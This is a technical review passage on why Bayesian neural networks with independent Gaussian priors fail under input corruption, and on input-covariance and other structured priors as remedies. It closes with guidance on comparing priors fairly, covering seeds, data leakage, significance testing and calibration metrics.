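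In their HMC experiments, Izmailov and colleagues got good results on unknown classes and bad ones on corruption. HMC told CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.881, against 0.853 for an ensemble. But it did badly on CIFAR-10-C, which applies many types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images at five intensities:

| ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) |
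|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64 | 70.91 |
| Stochastic-gradient MCMC, cyclical steps | 89.63 | 76.43 |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.32 | 78.80 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.49 | 76.99 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45 | 75.40 |
| Ordinary training | 83.44 | 71.04 |

HMC, the most faithful of these methods to the posterior, lost its whole six-point lead over ordinary training.

### Weights that the training data never use

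Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the failure to directions in which the training inputs never vary. For example, some pixels near the edge of MNIST images are always zero (black). In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights for those pixels don't affect any training prediction, so the likelihood doesn't depend on them. If the prior treats the weights as independent, their posterior is the same as their prior.

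Suppose 100 pixels are always zero in training, and a corruption sets them all to 0.5. With a prior standard deviation of $\tau$ for each weight, these pixels add a random amount to each first-layer unit, with standard deviation

$$\sqrt{100\times0.5^2\times\tau^2}=5\tau$$

With $\tau=1$ this is 5, which could easily drown out the unit's response to the digit. With $\tau=0.01$ it is 0.05 and hardly matters.

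Averaging over many sampled networks doesn't remove the problem. If a unit computes $\max(0,x)$ and its input would otherwise be zero, random contributions with a standard deviation of 5 raise its average output to about 2. In a linear model, the random contributions would average to zero, so the mean prediction would stay the same and only its uncertainty would grow.

A MAP estimate avoids this problem because the penalty on large weights is the only part of its objective that involves the unused weights, so minimizing the objective sets them to zero. Ordinary training can be fairly robust even without that penalty, since networks usually start with small weights. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues removed the penalty and started from larger weights, accuracy fell on most corruptions.

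The pixels don't have to be constant. If two pixels always have equal values in training, write their contribution to a unit as

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(w_1-w_2)(x_1-x_2)$$

The second term is zero for every training image, so under an isotropic Gaussian prior the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior distribution. When noise makes the pixels differ, this random difference is multiplied by a nonzero number. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the same for any direction in which the training inputs never vary. In convolutional layers, the relevant variation is within the patches that a kernel covers. A corner that is always black does no harm, because the kernel uses the same weights elsewhere in the image.

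They also tested the explanation on MNIST. Along directions in which the images hardly vary, sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly, while MAP weights stayed near zero. Noise along the 50 least variable directions hurt the Bayesian network but barely affected the MAP estimate. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 most variable directions.

Small training sets have the same weakness even with uncorrupted test images. Fifty MNIST images can differ from their average in at most 49 of 784 directions, and new digits will vary in others. With 50 training images, a fully connected network was 66.4% accurate with MAP training and 53.4% accurate with HMC. With 1,000 images, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.2% and 90.3%. These results count against the idea that Bayesian averaging helps most when data are scarce, at least with an independent Gaussian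 prior.

### How approximate inference hides the problem

Less accurate inference can protect a network from this failure. An ensemble averages several MAP estimates so, like theirs, its weights in unused directions are small. Mean-field inference often underestimates the variance of weight combinations that the data leave undetermined, which reduces the random response to noise. But it can lose this protection when a pixel is always zero in the training data, because it can then match the prior over that pixel's weights exactly.

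Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared these methods on a fully connected MNIST network, with accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5 | 70.6 | 86.7 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean-field | 97.9 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 82.1 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

Cooling the posterior helps with noise for a similar reason. At $T=0.01$, the standard deviation of an unused weight falls to a tenth of its prior value, so the noise of 5 in the example becomes 0.5. But in the MNIST experiments, cooling lowered accuracy on the brightness and stripe corruptions and hardly changed the average accuracy over all corruptions.

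### A prior that follows the inputs

The remedy in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* is to make the prior narrow wherever the inputs don't vary. For inputs with mean zero, the incoming weights of each first-layer unit get the prior

$$w\sim N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^\top$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha s^2+\epsilon$. An always-black pixel therefore gets weights with variance $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, this gives the standard deviation of 0.01 in the example above.

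For two pixels that are always equal and each have variance 1, with $\alpha=1$, the prior variance of $w_1-w_2$ is $2\epsilon=0.0002$, compared with 2 for independent weights of variance 1. The prior makes the two weights almost equal, so a difference between the pixels has little effect on their weighted sum.

In a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches the kernel is applied to. For a 5×5 greyscale kernel, it is a 25×25 matrix estimated from all the 5×5 patches in the training images. For colour images, the patches include all three channels, so the prior also correlates the red, green and blue kernels of an output channel, which the deep weight prior can't do.

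The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels, so it doesn't count the labels twice. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (Wang and Aitchison, 2022) shows that, if $\epsilon$ is ignored, the prior is equivalent to keeping independent weights and preprocessing every input by multiplying it by $\Sigma^{1/2}$. This multiplication shrinks the inputs along directions in which the training images hardly vary.

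### Which corruptions it helps with

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used this prior in the first layer and independent Gaussians in the other layers, and sampled with HMC. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, the prior raised accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values.

The prior improved on the independent Gaussian across most corruptions, especially noise, for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Both Bayesian networks became competitive with an ensemble of ten networks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, no other Bayesian variant consistently matched the ensemble's NLL and calibration. The Bayesian network was still less accurate than a single MAP estimate on images with reduced contrast.

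In the MNIST convolutional network, the prior gave no significant help with brightness or fog, and it made results slightly worse on the stripe corruption. These corruptions change the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel adds

$$c\sum_{a,b}w_{a,b}$$

to a kernel's output everywhere away from the image border. If this is a large negative number, a unit that computes $\max(0,x)$ gives zero at every position and the feature is lost. The brightness corruption shifts the average pixel by 1.44 standard deviations, and fog shifts it by 0.89. Overall brightness usually varies a lot between patches, which probably explains why the input-covariance prior leaves the sum of the weights free to be large.

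A second prior multiplies the usual Gaussian density by a Laplace density on the sum of each first-layer kernel's weights, which pulls the sum towards zero. This greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog corruptions but did not improve it under Gaussian noise. Choosing between the two priors requires some idea of how the inputs will be corrupted.

Making the prior variance fall faster from the most to the least variable directions involves a similar trade-off. It helped with Gaussian noise and zigzag lines but hurt with shifted digits and fog. Independent priors with heavy tails, such as the Laplace and Student-t, lack this structure and still did badly on Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

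The input-covariance prior also assumes that input directions with high variation are useful, which can be wrong. In one test, ten added pixels revealed the class of every training digit but not of the test digits. Because these pixels varied widely in training, the prior allowed them large weights. The prior lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% in the fully connected network and left it about the same in the convolutional one (64.3% and 64.4%). NLL got worse in both.

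### New domains and unknown classes

With independent priors, Bayesian convolutional networks trained on MNIST were nearly 20 percentage points less accurate on SVHN than a MAP-trained network or an ensemble. Those trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, were more accurate than the MAP-trained network but not the ensemble. The input-covariance prior gave some of its clearest gains on new domains, for the fully connected network on SVHN and the convolutional network on STL-10.

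Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues did not test whether the prior helps to detect unknown classes, and it could plausibly make detection worse. Random weights in unused directions make sampled networks give different predictions for a strange input, which is a useful warning. A network that ignores the edge pixels is better at classifying noisy digits, but it may also classify a picture with bright edges as a digit when it isn't one.

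Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, respond to unused directions in the opposite way. If a feature was constant in training and varies at test time, they argue, the network should become less certain, because the feature might matter. Their prior depends on the test input $x^*$ as well as the training inputs. For classification, it is

$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:N},x^*)\propto\exp\!\left(\sum_y\Big[\sum_{i=1}^N\log p(y\mid x_i,\theta)+\log p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\Big]\right)$$

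where $\theta$ holds the weights of the last layer. The inner terms cover every possible label, not just the true one, so the prior favours weights that spread probability evenly. With two classes, the term for $x^*$ makes weights that give it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 about 25 times as dense as weights that give it 0.99 and 0.01. The labelled training data then pull the weights back towards confident predictions where they have something to say.

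A network has to learn in advance to map each test input to an approximate posterior. Inputs from the shifted distribution are usually unavailable during training, so the method simulates them with small random subsamples of the training data. Slavutsky and Blei report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on simulated and real data.

The right approach depends on what the new variation means, and the training inputs alone aren't enough to determine that. Pixel noise carries no information about a digit, so ignoring it is sensible. But a blood measurement that was constant at one hospital and varies at another might be very informative, so ignoring it would be risky.

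### Follow-up tests in larger networks

The original tests of the input-covariance prior used small networks because HMC takes so much computation. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles*, tried the prior in ensembles of ten ResNet18 networks. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose only from 78.1% to 78.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 96.2%. Trinh and colleagues expected a small gain, since the members of an ensemble are close to MAP estimates and already have small weights in the unused directions. The result fits the theory, but it also means the prior is of little use to people who use ensembles.

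Their own method does better, at 80.5%, by using the input covariance during inference instead of in the prior. It pushes the ensemble members to respond to different features of the image, most strongly along directions in which the training images vary a lot. Training takes about three times as long.

A first-layer prior also can't deal with every change in later layers. *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks* (2022) points out that a corrupted input shifts the outputs of every layer. Wang and Aitchison correct each layer separately, transforming its outputs so that their mean and spatial covariance over a batch of test images match those from training. At the highest corruption intensity on CIFAR-10-C, this raised the accuracy of the original HMC samples by 24.6 percentage points and that of an ensemble by 12.4, and the two then performed about equally well.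 Correcting only the input was much less effective.

The method also beat the input-covariance prior on corrupted MNIST images, but the comparison is uneven because the method needs a batch of test images with similar corruption and the prior doesn't. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting unknown classes barely changed with CIFAR-100 images (0.851 to 0.848) and rose with SVHN images (0.874 to 0.920). So a network can be made robust to corruption without losing its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs, though these results don't show whether the prior also preserves that ability.

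Bayesian networks are sometimes more accurate than ordinary ones on corrupted inputs. In *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs* (2026), a Bayesian network that classified three-dimensional shapes was 81.8% accurate under heavy noise, compared with 75.7% for its non-Bayesian counterpart. The experiment compared Bayesian with ordinary training and did not compare different priors.

### What to expect from other structured priors

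The correlated Gaussian prior of Fortuin and colleagues resembles the input-covariance prior, because neighbouring pixels in photographs, like neighbouring weights under this prior, tend to have similar values, but it is much milder. For a 3×3 kernel with $\sigma=\lambda=1$, its variance is 0.47 along the checkerboard pattern and 2.8 along the uniform one, compared with 1 for both under an isotropic prior. If the data did not constrain the weights along these patterns, the random response to checkerboard noise would be about a third smaller than under the isotropic prior, and the response to a change in brightness would be about two thirds larger. The prior improved out-of-distribution detection in ResNet20, but this is evidence about unfamiliar images rather than corrupted ones.

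Priors learned from trained networks could offer more protection. The source networks for the deep weight prior were trained with L2 regularisation, so their kernels should have small weights along directions in which the source data hardly varied. A generative model fitted to those kernels could produce the same small weights in every layer, provided that the target images also hardly vary along those directions and the decoder's noise is small. Atanov and colleagues didn't test this on corrupted images. Harder and colleagues tested such kernels on corrupted images, but only as starting points for ordinary training, which largely avoids the problem anyway. Pearce and colleagues didn't test whether their Gabor prior offers this protection, because they never computed a posterior.

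The same reasoning applies to a prior taken from a pretrained network with SWAG. Weight decay has usually shrunk the unused combinations of weights by the time SWAG saves its snapshots, so the fitted Gaussian should be narrow along them. But Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' code adds 0.1 to the variance of every weight, which would reduce that protection.

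## Comparing a structured prior fairly with a factorised Gaussian

Most comparisons so far have changed the structure of the prior along with the scale of the weights, the inference method, the amount of tuning or the data used for the network. Researchers running a new comparison can hold these other factors fixed, and readers can check whether they did.

### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison first matches the overall scale of the weights, because otherwise the effect of a better scale can be mistaken for a benefit of structure. The simplest way is to rescale the structured covariance until its average variance per weight equals the factorised Gaussian's. A stricter test adds a scrambled version of the structured prior. For a 3×3 kernel, this means shuffling the nine positions and rearranging the rows and columns of the covariance matrix to match. The scrambled prior has the same set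 of variances and correlations but assigns them to different positions. If it does as well as the original, the gain did not come from smoothness across the kernel.

Priors with the same weight variance can still produce outputs of different scale. Kernels drawn from the correlated prior of Fortuin and colleagues respond more strongly to uniform brightness than kernels with independent weights of the same variance, so on smooth images the prior acts partly like a Gaussian with a larger variance. Tuning the Gaussian's variance helps avoid crediting structure for a gain that is due to a poorly chosen default variance.

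Harvey and colleagues re-tested fine-tuning and found it much stronger than earlier reports suggested. They ask that every baseline be tuned at least as much as the proposed method. They tuned each method separately at every training-set size and chose settings by the likelihood of held-out labels, which is safer than choosing by accuracy.

The comparison should also use the same inference method and the same compute for both priors, where compute means the gradient evaluations during training and the number of networks behind each prediction. Otherwise, the benefit of a better sampler or of averaging over more networks can be mistaken for the benefit of a better prior. The results should separately report the compute used to learn a prior from source data.

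Sweeping the temperature for both priors avoids comparing one at its best temperature with the other at $T=1$. Cooling the whole posterior also narrows the prior, so the Gaussian's variance needs tuning at each temperature, which Cheng and colleagues did not do. Results are worth reporting both at $T=1$ and at the temperature that does best on held-out data.

Priors should be compared at several training-set sizes, because results at one size can't show that a prior always helps or never does. When the training set is small, results also depend heavily on which images it contains. Across three sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the accuracy of Harvey and colleagues' ordinary fine-tuning ranged from 78.2% to 82.8%, a wider range than the 2.6-point gap between the average scores of their best and worst priors. Models with each prior should therefore be trained on the same subsets, and on more than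 one.

Results also vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) trained one CIFAR-10 network with 500 seeds and found accuracies near 90.5% as often as accuracies near 91.0%. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated another CIFAR-10 set-up 60,000 times. The standard deviation was 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. If each prior is run only once, chance alone could produce a gain as large as those many papers report.

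Picking the best seed doesn't help either. Jordan split the test images in half and found that the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. But after 4 epochs of training instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points and runs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, so comparisons of learning speed need more seeds.

### Baselines that isolate the prior

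Four baselines separate the prior from other things that come with it:

| Baseline | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|
| Pretrained weights as the starting point only, with weight decay towards zero | The prior adds something beyond a good start |
| Isotropic Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights | The learned covariance adds something beyond the centre |
| Ordinary training with temperature scaling | The uncertainty is better than a one-number correction provides |
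| Deep ensemble of equally many networks | The posterior adds something beyond averaging |

A prior over individual kernels, such as the deep weight prior, is not centred on a pretrained network. The nearest equivalent of the first baseline is therefore to draw the initial kernels from the prior and then train with ordinary weight decay.

Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw class scores by one number, fitted on held-out images, before turning them into probabilities. It is unrelated to the posterior temperature $T$. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the network gives the first class a probability of 0.88, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 0.73. The most probable label never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, applied temperature scaling to an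 image classifier pretrained on a large photo collection. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.026 and NLL from 0.65 to 0.57. A Bayesian network that improves calibration by less than that hasn't justified its extra computation. A fair comparison also applies temperature scaling to the Bayesian networks, using the same held-out images.

Deep ensembles are a strong baseline. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) compared ways of averaging over the weights of networks that make predictions for tables of data. A plain ensemble gave most of the attainable gain with the same compute at prediction time and no sampler to tune. This baseline is especially important when a sampler starts its chains from ensemble members, as in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025). Starting there introduces some bias but makes sampling more stable. If the starting networks predict just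 as well as the samples, neither the sampling nor the prior added much.

### Overlap between source and target data

Learning a prior uses extra data, which may include some of the target test images. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched popular image datasets for identical or nearly identical images shared between training and test sets. They found overlaps of up to 10%, which generally inflated scores.

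For priors learned from ImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, exact copies of test images in the ImageNet data probably matter little. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) found 137 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in ImageNet's training set, and its best network scored 98.04% with them and 98.02% without them. The effect could be larger in a small-data experiment. If a network would otherwise classify 80% of those 137 images correctly, and having seen them in ImageNet raises that to 100%, its test accuracy rises by 0.27 points. This could account for a reported gain of a quarter of a point, but not for a gain of two points.

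Removing duplicate images doesn't always remove the overlap between training and test data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public collection of brain tumour scans. Removing the 460 test images that also appeared in the training set left the best network's score at 0.950. But for nearly all the test images with a traceable origin, the training set still contained another slice from the same patient. So a score that stays high after duplicates are removed doesn't prove that the test is clean, and medical data need to be split by patient.

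One of the deep weight prior's experiments learns the prior from CIFAR-100 and applies it to CIFAR-10. The two datasets share no classes or images, but Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, note that both were sampled from a larger collection, Tiny Images. A kernel prior can therefore learn quirks of how those images were shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and might help less with photographs from elsewhere. Barz and Denzler also found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images have near-duplicates in its training set. These duplicates are available under both priors but reward memorisation, so the ciFAIR test set replaces the affected test images.

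The best precaution against test images leaking into the source data is to remove their near-duplicates before learning the prior. Starting the Gaussian baseline from the same pretrained weights also helps, because any leaked images then benefit the baseline too.

### Is the difference in accuracy real?

Suppose a network with the Gaussian prior gets 90.0% of 10,000 test images right, and one with the structured prior gets 90.6%. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.30 points for the first network and 0.29 for the second. Treating the two results as independent gives

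$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.30^2+0.29^2}}\approx\frac{0.6}{0.42}\approx1.4$$

standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time.

But both networks classified the same images and probably failed on many of the same hard ones. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the second network gets right, and $c$ the number that only the first gets right. The standard error of the difference is then

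$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

With $b=300$ and $c=240$, the standard error is 0.23 points, so the same gap is 2.6 standard errors and the probability falls to about 1%. If the networks' errors were unrelated, $b$ and $c$ would be about 906 and 846, and the gap would again be 1.4 standard errors. Readers can't work out $b$ and $c$ from the two accuracies alone, so if a paper reports nothing else, they can only use the weaker test. McNemar's test, the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same data, also uses $b$ and $c$.

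Seeds and test images are separate sources of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) makes this distinction for language models. Repeating the training on one test set shows only the seed noise. Suppose that seeds alone give each accuracy a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in Jordan's long runs. The difference between two single runs then has seed noise of 0.21 points, and the choice of test images contributes 0.09, because the squares add up to $0.23^2$. Averaging the accuracies over five seeds per prior cuts the seed noise to 0.09 and leaves the test-image noise unchanged. The total is 0.13, so a gap of 0.6 points would be about 4.5 standard errors.

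With small training sets, the choice of training images is a third source of noise. The natural way to measure it is to compute the difference between the priors on each training subset and see how much that difference varies.

Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two priors are equally good. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two classifiers of gastrointestinal images for equivalence. It fixed a margin of 3 points in advance and checked whether the data ruled out a larger difference in either direction. For priors, the margin would have to be much smaller, since many of the reported gains are under a point.

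### How calibration error can mislead

ECE can improve while the network gets worse. Take 1,000 test images and two confidence bins, one above 0.8 and one below:

| Prior | Images in bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian | 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Structured | 500 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Structured | 500 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

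The Gaussian's ECE is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.10=0.07$, and the structured prior's is $0.5\times0+0.5\times0.02=0.01$. The structured prior is better calibrated, but its accuracy is 74%, compared with 78% for the Gaussian.

The Brier score catches this. In its simplest form it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, the bin's score is

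$$(\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc})^2+\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})$$

The first term measures miscalibration. The second is small only if the predictions in the bin are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Averaged over the images, the two terms are 0.0055 and 0.1500 for the Gaussian, and 0.0002 and 0.1668 for the structured prior. The total rises from 0.156 to 0.167, so the structured prior is worse overall. NLL splits into two parts in a similar way.

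In an extreme case, Chidambaram and Ge replaced their classifier's confidence on every image with its average accuracy on held-out images. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002 and accuracy stayed at 85.1%, but NLL more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45, because the classifier's confidence no longer differed between easy and hard images. A paper that reported only ECE and accuracy would make this change look like a large improvement.

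NLL and the Brier score can't fully replace calibration error. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) notes that a model can score well on them because it is accurate, even if it is poorly calibrated, and that different scores can rank the same models differently. It is therefore sensible to report accuracy, calibration error and at least one of NLL and the Brier score.

#### Bins and sample size

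The ECE of a finite test set also depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.6, half have 0.8, and 70% of each half are right. The average confidence is 0.7, so the gap is zero, but putting the two halves in separate bins gives a gap of 0.1 in each. On simulated data in *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), ECE changed by up to 0.02 as the number of bins increased from 5 to 50. Some reported calibration differences between priors are smaller than this change.

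Small samples inflate expected calibration error (ECE). If a perfectly calibrated network makes 100 predictions of confidence 0.9 in each of ten bins, the fraction correct in each bin has a standard deviation of 0.03 around 0.9. The average gap between accuracy and confidence is then about 0.024, even though the true error is zero. With 1,000 predictions per bin, it is 0.008. This bias doesn't cancel when comparing two priors, because it depends on confidence. At confidence 0.6 and 100 predictions per bin it is 0.039, so a less confident network can look worse calibrated even when it isn't.

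Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measured how often such overestimates occur on tasks with a known calibration error. On two-class problems, most estimators that fit the relation between confidence and accuracy on the test points were too high on 69% to 98% of draws. The paper's alternative learns a correction to the probabilities on part of the test set and measures how much the correction helps on the rest. On average, this estimate cannot exceed the true error, and variants of it were too high on only 13% to 34% of draws. It was the best method for ranking models on problems with more than two classes, but the estimators that reuse the test points did better at ranking two-class models by average absolute error.

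Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that without assumptions about the data, every estimator of calibration error can be badly wrong on average, however large the sample. For yes-or-no predictions, they propose a measure that doesn't use bins. It sorts the test points by predicted probability, subtracts the prediction from the outcome at each point, multiplies the differences for neighbouring points and averages the products. In a calibrated model the differences have no consistent sign, so the products average to zero. In expectation, the measure never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and it is close to that error unless miscalibration changes erratically with confidence. For a network with many classes, one could apply the measure to whether the top label is right.

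### Signs of trouble

If a factorised Gaussian with a different variance performs as well as the structured prior, the structured prior's original advantage came from its scale, not its structure. If the best Gaussian variance is at the edge of the search range, the comparison is suspect, since a wider search might have removed the difference.

If a structured prior beats a factorised Gaussian only at low temperature, it may simply be a good penalty for nearly ordinary training, because very cold sampling is close to MAP estimation. That can be useful, but it isn't evidence that averaging over the posterior works better under the new prior. Comparing MAP estimates under the two priors takes little compute, and if the performance gap between them is just as large, the averaging isn't responsible for it.

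Chains that have not mixed can bias the comparison towards either prior. In one experiment in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, the Gaussian's chains had better diagnostics than those of the new structured priors. A structured prior could therefore perform worse because its posterior is harder to sample, or better because its chains never left a good starting point. The chains in that experiment also looked better mixed in their predictions than in their weights. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) recommends checking mixing in both predictions and weights, without penalising chains for settling on different solutions.

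A chain can predict accurately before it has converged, according to earlier evidence cited in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026). In that paper's own experiment, three samplers started from MAP estimates that underestimated the noise in the data. Two corrected the error, but the third corrected only part of it, so its noise estimate stayed too low. A practical test is to double the length of the chains under both priors and start some of them from different points. If the gap between the priors' results changes noticeably, the sampler caused at least part of it.
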